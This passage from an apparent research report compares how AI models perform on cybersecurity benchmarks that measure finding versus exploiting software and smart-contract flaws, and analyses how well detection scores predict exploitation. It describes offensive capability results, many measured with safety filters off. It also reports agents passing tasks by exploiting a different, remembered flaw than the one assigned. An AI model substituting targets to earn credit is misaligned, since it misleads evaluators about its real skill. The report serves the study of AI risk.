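The "any flaw" column is relevant to the boundary between discovery and execution because it includes successes with a flaw other than the one the agent was given. GPT-5.5 had 90 of these and Mythos Preview had 69. Most often, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the given one. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was useless and looked for another. The model may have remembered some of these flaws, since the software was old and its flaws were public. Including these successes raises GPT-5.5's total from 76% to 93% of Mythos Preview's.

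Other choices affected the scores too:

- **Time.** With six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour. Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 within the first half hour.
- **Persistence.** Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6. It often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited, and spent an average of $3.40 on each task, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6.
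- **Safeguards.** The main experiment ran with the companies' filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.
- **Prompts.** Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. If the file helped, part of Mythos Preview's lead came from it.

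The models also solved different tasks, with only 91 successes shared by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Across all models, including the longer runs, 239 of the flaws were exploited by at least one agent, so someone with access to several models could exploit considerably more flaws than the best single score indicates.

### Crashes and exploits scored side by side

ExploitGym can't show how often a model gets stuck between triggering a flaw and exploiting it, because the agent starts with the trigger. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored both steps on the same 100 tasks, taken from 53 projects. Agents received compiled versions of a program from before and after a security update, without source code or a description of the flaw. This imitates an attacker who studies an update to work out what it fixed, then attacks people who haven't installed it.

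For the first score, the agent had to produce an input that triggered the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. For the second, it had to break into a running copy of the old version and retrieve a protected text.

| Agent | Triggered the flaw | Exploited the program | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 |
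| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 |

Codex and Claude Code were almost equal at triggering flaws, but Codex exploited more than three times as many programs. They would have seemed about equally dangerous if only triggering had been measured.

Some of the gap must come from flaws that nobody could exploit. To reduce this problem, Wijayadi and colleagues looked at the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. Codex caused a crash but got no further on 2 of these tasks, Claude Code on 13 and Kimi Code on 17. For the two weaker agents, much of the gap therefore reflects a lack of skill. The comparison favors Codex, because its own successes largely determined which tasks were included.

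Wijayadi and colleagues graded each task by how hard its flaw was to locate and trigger. Between the easiest and hardest groups, Codex's rate of triggering flaws fell from 95% to 85%, but its exploitation rate rose from 15% to 27.5%. They suggest that larger programs may give an attacker more to use once a flaw has been triggered, but the groups are too small to establish this.

They also varied the information given to the agents. On 20 tasks, access to the updated program raised Codex's rate of triggering flaws from 55% to 90% and its exploitation rate from 10% to 25%. But on 50 tasks where the agents already had both versions of the program, adding a written description of the flaw changed Codex's exploitation rate from 24% to 20%, a difference of two tasks. GPT-4 depended heavily on descriptions in 2024, but a description probably adds little for an agent that can work out the flaw from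 the update.

As in ExploitGym, exploitation sometimes included discovering another flaw. Together, the three agents produced 26 successful exploits. In 17, the update pointed directly to the flaw that the agent used. In four others, Codex rejected the repaired flaw as too weak and found a better one.

Finally, Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding standard protections, and ran Codex on them again. It triggered 15 of the flaws and exploited two. They caution that this 90% drop in exploits reflects variation between runs and technical failures as well as the protections.

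Another experiment in the paper can be used to estimate how much of this was chance. Codex attempted 20 tasks three times each. Its exploitation rate was 11.7% in one attempt, 20% in the better of two and 25% in the best of three. These figures are possible only if seven of the 60 runs succeeded, with three tasks exploited once, two exploited twice and none three times. After one successful run, the chance that another run at the same task also succeeded was therefore two in seven, or 29%. At that rate, repeating the 20 exploited tasks without new protections would have produced about six successes. The protections would then explain a fall from about six to two, instead of from 20 to two. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven successes, but it shows why an experiment of this kind needs a repeat under the original conditions.

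### The change over 2026

According to Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits, even in simulations with most defences off. In Anthropic's work on the browser Firefox, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 found many flaws but could exploit few of them. Penligent, a security vendor, wrote in a blog post about the work that discovery was improving quickly at the time, while full exploits remained more difficult.

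Anthropic turned this work into a test. The agent receives crashes from Firefox 147 and has to develop an exploit that runs its own code in the browser's JavaScript engine. There are 50 categories of crash with five trials each, making 250 trials. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), gives these results:

| Model | Any success, including partial control | Full code execution |
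|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |

Opus 4.6 thus succeeded fully in two trials and Mythos Preview in 181, though different trials could exploit the same flaw. Anthropic also ran a version without the top two flaws, which suggests that many of the successes may have depended on those two. The target lacked Firefox's process sandbox and other layers of defence, so even a full success would not have compromised an ordinary user's computer.

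From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the ability to trigger flaws grew much less than the ability to exploit them. *Section 3*, another summary of the system card, reports that the score rose from 67% to 83% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which the agent receives a description of a known flaw and must make the program crash. Successes on ExploitGym rose from 15 to 157. Opus 4.6 could already trigger most of the flaws in CyberGym, so that score had less room to rise.

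Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into one measure, the Cyber-ECI. Most test exploit development, but some cover cyber ranges and smart contracts. In June, Epoch AI compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, but both results suggest faster progress than the earlier trend.

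According to Epoch AI, some observers thought the two models were about equal because some early comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Much of the measured lead came from harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it used public records of serious flaws at 21 organisations. The number of recorded flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in usage credits for this kind of work at the time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding, and AISLE's results with small models support this possibility. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited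 project that other AI tools had already examined. The project's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

By September, newer models had overtaken Mythos Preview at exploitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores, with safeguards off:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | ExploitBench, recent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
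| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not given | 30.4% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 28.4% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | not given |

These percentages are not directly comparable with the May results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the ExploitBench score averages the capabilities a model demonstrated over five attempts, with full credit for code execution, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% is not necessarily the share of flaws it exploited. Astra's score of 100% does mean that it reached code execution in every task, which Mythos Preview had done in 18 of 41 with three attempts at each.

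Set-up can matter as much as a new generation of model. OpenAI used a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks and ran its own models with no time limit. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 13.4% for GPT-5.5. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber was only slightly better at triggering flaws, scoring 85.6% on CyberGym compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

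Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also overstates its skill. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different public flaw that it recalled in the same software. The assigned flaw was the 2023 one for which Mythos Preview had carried out the plan Lee once dismissed. ExploitBench gave credit for taking control by any route, whereas ExploitGym used a judge to reject such substitutions.

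On OpenAI's replacement test, which uses more recent flaws, Astra's 39.0% is still a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%. The 300-turn limit partly explains Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits. The budget therefore held back at least this model, although Lee and Brumley had doubted that it explained the failures of the public models in May.

The newer test counts only code execution, includes official Chrome releases among its targets, and may contain flaws that no one could exploit within its rules, so the difference between Astra's 100% and 39.0% does not measure how much it remembered.

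### How better exploitation improves discovery

A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so a model that is good at exploitation can remove many false findings before a person sees them.

Suppose a scan flags 1,000 possible flaws, of which 50 are real, and the model reports only the flaws it can exploit. A model that can exploit 10% of the real flaws would report five and discard 45, while one that can exploit 80% would report 40. The second model is no better at noticing suspicious code, but its users receive eight times as many confirmed flaws, with hardly any false ones.

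Epoch AI thinks this explains part of Mythos Preview's practical value. Maintainers at curl and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false findings it produced. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to repair first. Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation may therefore be part of the reason outside firms confirmed a high share of its findings.

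This kind of filter removes real flaws that the model can't exploit, which is a drawback for defenders because a more skilful attacker might exploit them later. Requiring only an input that causes a crash is a weaker filter that keeps more of the real flaws, but it doesn't show how serious each one is.

### A lasting gap or a delay of months

The gap between triggering flaws and exploiting them could last, or models could learn to exploit flaws a few months after they learn to trigger them.

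CyberBinGym offers the best evidence for a lasting gap. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are newer than Mythos Preview, but they still triggered flaws more often than they exploited them, by 68 and 79 percentage points respectively. Hardened targets also remained difficult for Astra. In tests that Irregular ran for OpenAI on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

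ExploitBench results over time suggest a delay between models being able to trigger a flaw and being able to take control. In May, no public model in the main arm achieved code execution on any of the 41 flaws, but in September Astra achieved it in every task. Even if some of those successes came from memory, Astra's results on recent flaws and in Irregular's tests show that much of the improvement was real.

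Even a perfect attacker would score lower on exploitation than on triggering, because some flaws can only cause crashes. If only 65% of ExploitGym's flaws permit code execution, an agent that starts with a working trigger for every flaw will have an exploitation score at least 35 points below its triggering score. An evaluator who attributes the whole difference to missing skill will overestimate how much the model could improve.

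The evidence fits a delay of months for any fixed set of flaws and defences, with a new gap when evaluators move to harder targets. OpenAI's tests include an example of how short the delay can be. In the browser test that contributed to Astra's "Critical" rating, experts supervised the model for safety and offered no ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

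In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra to paying customers less than four months later. The released version refuses to write exploits, so that safeguard, rather than the model's skill, is now the main limit on what ordinary users can do with it.

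## Whether detection scores predict exploitation scores

Predictive validity is how well a score on one test forecasts performance on another task that matters more. A flight school's aptitude test has predictive validity if applicants who score well go on to fly well. AI evaluators want to know whether a model that is good at finding flaws is also good at exploiting them because, if so, the cheaper test could replace the other.

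Detection scores could predict how models rank on exploitation, or they could predict each model's exploitation score. The ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but applying a danger threshold requires the score itself.

Checking either forecast requires scores for the same models on both detection and exploitation, and smart contracts are a good source of such scores. A smart contract is a program that holds money on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. A flaw in one often lets an attacker steal the money directly, whereas a browser attack requires a long series of steps to get from a crash to control. An evaluator can let an agent attack a private copy of the blockchain and count the money it steals.

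### EVMbench and its hints

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark, built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, of about 120 serious smart contract flaws from 40 audits. Most of the audits were public competitions in which independent researchers look for flaws. In the Detect task, the agent reads a project's code and writes a report, and an AI judge counts how many of the flaws known from the audit appear in it. In the Exploit task, the contracts run on a private test blockchain and the agent has to drain their funds. In the Patch task, the agent has to repair the code.

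Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best exploitation score, about 72%. GPT-5, released six months earlier, scored 33.3% on exploitation. Hints raised one model's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. The benchmark's paper concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck", and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* repeated this conclusion.

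The reasoning is sound but limited. Without hints, an agent has to find the flaw before it can exploit it, so the Exploit task is a small end-to-end test. If telling the agent about the flaw removes nearly all the failures, most of them must have come from not finding it.

But the hints also covered the grading. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) quotes a breakdown for GPT-5.2, with slightly different totals because the paper exists in two versions. The model's score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% with a hint about how the flaw worked, and to 95.8% with further hints about the grading. Only 14 of the 33 points came from the hint about the flaw. Hints about the grading may help an agent find the flaw, but they may also help it carry out the attack in the way the grader expects.

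The scores of 45.6% and 72% also cover different sets of flaws, because the Exploit task includes only 24 of the flaws in the Detect task. If GPT-5.2 could exploit 95.8% of those 24 once it knew about them, its unaided score of 62.5% implies that it found about 65% of them. Yet in Peng and colleagues' tests, the same model detected at most 28.3% of the full set. The 24 flaws may be easier to find. The agents may also search harder when they have funds to drain, since OpenAI noticed that they sometimes stopped after reporting a single issue in the Detect task.

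The list of flaws has errors too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the benchmark and judged four of its high-severity flaws invalid because the described attacks would not work. An agent that correctly left them out would lose marks. These four are about 3% of the total, enough to change the order of models with similar scores. OpenZeppelin also pointed out that most of the audits were public before the models finished training, so some of the detection score may come from memory.

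### No success in 110 attempts

Peng and colleagues, of Zhejiang University and the blockchain security company BlockSec, ran EVMbench with more models and settings. They also collected 22 real thefts that took place after mid-February 2026. All the models they tested had been released by then or were about to be, so their agents could not have seen the flaws exploited in them during training.

Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of its 20 graded incidents (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex detected 13 of 22 (59%). For exploitation, five agents had up to six hours per incident, working on a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft. Any net profit counted as a success, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

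Peng and colleagues conclude that this directly contradicts EVMbench's claim about discovery. But the agents had no hints, so each attempt tested both stages and could have failed at either. Many agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan of attack, which may mean they had not recognised the flaw. Others gave up after several failed transactions or could not put the steps of the attack together.

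The detection results for the same incidents help distinguish these explanations. The five closest matching configurations detected the flaw in 52 of 103 graded cases. If the agents found flaws at the same rate while trying to exploit them, they found the flaw in about 55 of the 110 exploitation attempts, all of which failed. Their chance of exploiting a flaw they had found would then probably be below about 5%, which supports Peng and colleagues.

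However, this estimate overstates the agents' detection ability, because the Detect task has no penalty for false reports. An agent that lists 20 suspicions gets full credit if one of them is right, but before it can exploit anything, it still has to work out which suspicion to pursue.

### Success on all 12 recent contracts

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic published a very different result from an updated version of SCONE-bench, another benchmark of smart contracts. The updated version used 12 real exploits reported after 1 January 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds. The next-best model took about $20 million.

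As in Peng and colleagues' test, the agent had to find the flaw itself. A stronger model partly explains the different result, because Mythos Preview appeared only after Peng and colleagues had finished their experiments. But it can't fully explain it, because an older model had also succeeded on a similar test. When Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts from after its training data ended. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was among the agents that exploited none of Peng and colleagues' 22 incidents.

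The two tests differ in several other ways. The time limit, starting funds and profit threshold for SCONE-bench below come from its original version.

| | Peng and colleagues' incidents | SCONE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the flaw | None | None |
| Information about the contract | Agent looks up balances and other data | Code, balances and trading data supplied |
| Starting funds | Agent has to prepare the tokens it needs | 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's currency |
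| Time limit | 6 hours | 60 minutes |
| Attempts that count | One | Best of eight |
| Success | Any net profit | Profit of at least 0.1 units of the currency |

The number of attempts makes a large difference. An agent that succeeds on 12% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. But this can't explain the whole gap either. To exploit 65% of the contracts in eight tries each, Opus 4.5 must have had an average success rate of at least 12% per try. At that rate, 110 attempts would produce about 13 successes, but none succeeded.

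The starting funds are a more promising explanation. Peng and colleagues list borrowing funds and combining several transactions among the things their agents failed at, and an agent that starts with ample funds can often skip the borrowing. The supplied data would also save work. Nobody has run the same model under both sets of rules, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

These results limit what either side can claim, but they don't settle which stage is harder. Peng and colleagues showed that AI agents can score well on detection and still fail completely at exploitation under demanding conditions. SCONE-bench showed that agents don't always fail this way, even when they have to find the flaw themselves.

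### A worked rank correlation

Peng and colleagues observed that a model's ranking on detection did not predict its ranking on exploitation. A rank correlation expresses this as one number. The usual one is Spearman's, which compares the order of the models on the two tests and ignores the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models it is approximately

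ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

This report calculates the ranks and correlation below from Peng and colleagues' published EVMbench scores. They did not report either. Fifteen configurations, each a model with a particular scaffold and setting, have scores on both tasks. The labels "low" to "extra high" refer to how much reasoning the model was set to do. Tied configurations share the average of their ranks.

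| Configuration | Detect | Rank | Exploit | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 1 | 58.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, custom tools | 37.5% | 2 | 20.8% | 14 | 144 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 3 | 32.0% | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 4 | 36.1% | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 5 | 61.1% | 1 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 28.3% | 6.5 | 23.6% | 13 | 42.25 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 28.3% | 6.5 | 29.2% | 11.5 | 25 |
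| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 27.5% | 8 | 41.7% | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 9 | 29.2% | 11.5 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 25.8% | 10 | 16.7% | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high | 25.0% | 11 | 45.8% | 4.5 | 42.25 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 24.2% | 12 | 37.5% | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 22.5% | 13 | 41.4% | 7 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 21.7% | 14 | 49.7% | 3 | 121 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 15 | 45.8% | 4.5 | 110.25 |

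The last column adds up to 663. Unrelated rankings of 15 items would give 560 on average, so these two rankings are slightly further apart than expected by chance. The formula gives 1 − (6 × 663)/(15 × 224) = −0.18, and correcting exactly for ties gives −0.19.

Taken at face value, this negative correlation means AI systems better at finding flaws were slightly worse at exploiting them. This is surprising because the Exploit task includes finding the flaw, which should push the correlation up. But several features of the data make the correlation unreliable.

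The 15 configurations use only eight models, so they are not all independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.6 to 0.4. Averaging each model's scores across its settings and then ranking the eight models gives a correlation of −0.03, with an interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.7. The three Gemini configurations also have a large influence on the result. The correlation for the other 12 is 0.05.

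Exploitation scores are noisy. Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and Exploit has only 16 tasks, so one flaw changes the score by about four percentage points. GPT-5.2 scored from 16.7% to 37.5% depending on its reasoning setting, and the lowest setting did best. Scores also varied a lot between laboratories. EVMbench's developers reported 72.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 62.5% for GPT-5.2, but Peng and colleagues' best results for these models were 49.7% and 37.5%. Their use of a third-party service to reach the models may explain part of the difference. The top detection score changed only from 45.6% to 47.5%.

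Noise in the scores moves the measured correlation between them towards zero. If repeat runs correlate at 0.6 for the detection test and 0.5 for the exploitation test, a true correlation of 0.7 between the two stages would appear as 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.38.

Peng and colleagues report detection scores for eight configurations on both EVMbench and the 22 real incidents, which allows a rough check on how much agreement to expect. The two sets of scores have a correlation of only 0.36, although both measure detection. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which ranked second on EVMbench and last on the incidents. If scores on one detection test can't reliably predict scores on another, they are unlikely to predict exploitation scores any better.

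The developers released all eight models within five months of each other. Eleven of the 15 detection scores lie between 21.7% and 30.8%, a difference of 11 flaws out of 120. Such a narrow range can weaken a correlation, an effect statisticians call "range restriction". For example, a school entrance exam may predict grades well across all applicants but poorly among the admitted students, who all did well on it. Small differences in reasoning settings, scaffolds or luck can likewise change the ranking of similar models.

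### A wider range of models

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models and found a much higher correlation. It collected 541 real attacks on smart contracts and tested 10 agents. For detection, the agent had to name both the kind of flaw and the function containing it. For exploitation, which used 200 cases, the agent received this information at the start and had to write a working attack. The exploitation score was the share of the original attacker's profit that the agent captured, capped at 100%. This design separates the two stages more cleanly than EVMbench does.

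| Agent | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 43.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9% | 37.4% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 17.7% | 17.5% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 16.8% | 24.9% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 6.5% | 3.6% |
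| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.7 | 4.6% | 12.0% |

The same calculation gives squared differences that add up to 38 and a correlation of 0.77. Of the 45 pairs of agents, 37 are in the same order on both tasks. Five of the eight reversals involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked second at detection and seventh at exploitation.

Among the six models with the highest detection scores, the correlation falls to 0.37. The drop is due almost entirely to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it looks like range restriction. Without that model, the correlation is 0.95 across the other nine models and 0.9 across the five left in the top group. One unusual model affects the correlation more in a small group of similar models than in a large, varied one.

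Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much better at detection than at exploitation in Peng and colleagues' EVMbench results, where it used a different scaffold and worked on different flaws. The gap appeared on two separate benchmarks, which suggests that it reflects the model rather than chance. In both cases, an evaluator who relied on the detection score would have overestimated the model's skill at exploitation.

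Memory of past attacks may also help detection more than exploitation. Huang and colleagues compared older attacks with 86 from 2025 or later, which they say came after every model's training data ended. Detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower on the recent attacks, while exploitation and patching scores differed by only two to six points. For Opus 4.7, detection fell from 36.3% to 20.9% and exploitation from 44.9% to 38.8%. Remembering an article about an old attack can be enough to name the faulty function, but the exploitation task gives every agent that name.

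The real effect of memory may be larger, because some of the 86 "recent" attacks may not have been new to two of the models Huang and colleagues tested. According to OpenZeppelin, the training data of Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025. A model's detection score on old flaws is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it would find new ones, or do anything that depends on finding them.

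### A common factor behind benchmark scores

The correlation in CyberChainBench fits a broader pattern in which models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects differ. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that about one in four pairs of models changes order between two benchmarks.

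Factor analysis tests whether a few underlying quantities can account for many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single factor explained 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

Some analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two such studies. An early one, of 29 models, found several related abilities, including comprehension and reasoning, and a larger one found a general factor plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one dominant dimension and a smaller one, which it names after Anthropic's Claude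 models. Individual pairs of tests can also be nearly uncorrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge was 0.04, though some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. It examined 23 tasks and found that most separated strong models from weak ones along a single dominant dimension. Adding more tasks may therefore reveal little about a model's particular strengths. This supports using a combined index, such as Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, to track overall progress, but such an index could hide that a model is much better at one stage than another.

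The range of models tested affects all these figures. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, correlations are higher when a benchmark includes models from many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A high correlation across old and new models doesn't show that a benchmark can rank the current ones.

### Rising together across generations

Dates from the NIST-led survey by Lbath and colleagues also suggest that the stages advance together. The survey rates autonomy from A0 to A5 and records when AI systems first reached each level on real software. At A3, an agent plans and runs the task but needs a person to prepare the target or help when it gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task alone on a given target, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets.

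| Level and accuracy | Discovery | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| A3, most results correct | October 2024 | May 2024 |
| A4, most results correct | June 2025 | June 2025 |
| A4, as accurate as an expert | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| A4, expert accuracy on heavily audited code | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| A5, most results correct | July 2026 | July 2026 |

The dates are identical from A4 onwards, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both dates often come from the same sources. A system that reports confirmed flaws has usually proved them as well. The survey also counts a discovery result only if most of the reported flaws are real, which is hard without some way of validating them. Validation stops at proving the flaw, so the dates provide little evidence about whether a system can complete an attack.

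Comparing successive versions of the same models is a more direct test. Peng and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex are averages over four reasoning settings, and their Gemini figures are from runs without custom tools.

| Change of version | Benchmark | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | EVMbench | 30.8% to 47.5% | 36.1% to 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | EVMbench | 26.7% to 29.2% | 29.2% to 61.1% |
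| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex | EVMbench | 26.7% to 24.2% | 26.7% to 44.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | EVMbench | 16.7% to 35.0% | 45.8% to 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | CyberChainBench | 17.7% to 32.5% | 17.5% to 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | CyberChainBench | 32.5% to 37.5% | 43.3% to 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | CyberChainBench | 30.9% to 33.8% | 37.4% to 42.3% |

Both scores rose in five of the seven cases, but the sizes of the increases were largely unrelated. Sonnet's detection score rose by less than three points while its exploitation score more than doubled. An evaluator who tested only detection would have concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly less capable than GPT-5.2, although it was much better at exploitation.

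A simple model shows how the stages can rise together while rankings within a generation disagree. Suppose each stage score is the sum of a general ability, which affects both stages, and a separate skill, which affects only one. If the two separate skills vary equally and independently, the correlation between the scores is

G² / (G² + S²),

where *G* is the spread (standard deviation) of general ability among the models and *S* is the spread of each separate skill. Across several generations, general ability might vary three times as much as the separate skills, which gives a correlation of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models released at about the same time, it might vary only half as much, which gives 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The stages are related in the same way in both groups, but a small sample from the second group could easily produce a correlation below zero.

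This would account for both the 0.77 in CyberChainBench and the −0.19 in Peng and colleagues' data. It also suggests that a large improvement in detection scores over models from a year earlier is a reason to expect better exploitation and to test for it. But a lead of a few points over a rival released in the same month is almost no evidence about which model is better at exploitation.

Even the correlation across generations may overstate how well detection scores predict exploitation scores, because almost all scores rise over time. A model's release date might predict its exploitation score about as well as its detection score does. A stricter test would be whether models that are unusually good at detection for their release date are also unusually good at exploitation. That would require many more models than the eight or ten in these comparisons, with repeated runs of each on the same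 flaws.

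## From stage scores to a complete attack

Detection scores would not give the probability that a model completes a whole attack, even if they predicted exploitation scores perfectly. An attack may have dozens of steps, and the model has to complete all of them in one run. An evaluator who has only stage scores must combine them, most obviously by multiplying them.

### The product rule

Suppose an attack has three stages in a fixed order. The agent's chance of completing it is

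P(attack) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2),

where the vertical bar means "given success at". The rule is exact for any strict chain. But P(2 | 1) is the agent's success rate at stage 2 in the runs where its own work got it through stage 1, which can differ a lot from its score on a separate test of stage 2.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long chain:

| Success rate per step | Completes 2 steps | Completes 10 steps | Completes 32 steps |
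|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 72% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% becomes almost four times as likely to complete a 32-step task. On a test of 100 separate steps, the same improvement would mean one failure instead of five, which is easy to mistake for noise. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that a slight fall in an agent's error rate can therefore look like the sudden emergence of a new ability.

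The same arithmetic works with hours instead of steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes 80% of the time. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of expert work, a horizon of four hours gives it a 33% chance of completing a 20-hour attack (0.8 to the fifth power). A horizon of eight hours gives it a 57% chance. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two leading models beat that trend. On these assumptions, leading models would go from usually failing at such an attack to usually succeeding in less than five months. However, AISI can't tell how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer, because only six of its isolated tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

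### Why separate scores mislead

An evaluator who multiplies separately measured scores can end up too high or too low.

An estimate based on stage scores can be too high partly because the evaluator usually starts each stage test with an accurate description of the flaw and a working machine. In a full attack, the agent starts each stage with whatever it has produced so far, which might be an exploit that works only one time in three. Errors can also carry forward. An agent that misrecords which password belongs to which machine may pass the current stage and fail three stages later, but a test of the current stage ends before the mistake has any effect.

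Real attackers sometimes get clean handovers too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that used another model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money.

Retries have the opposite effect. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each of 32 steps finishes 0.08% of the time if it gets one try per step. If it gets a second, independent try at each step, its chance per step rises to 96% and its chance of finishing rises to 27%. If the stage tests allowed only one try, the product of their scores would be far too low for an agent that can retry.

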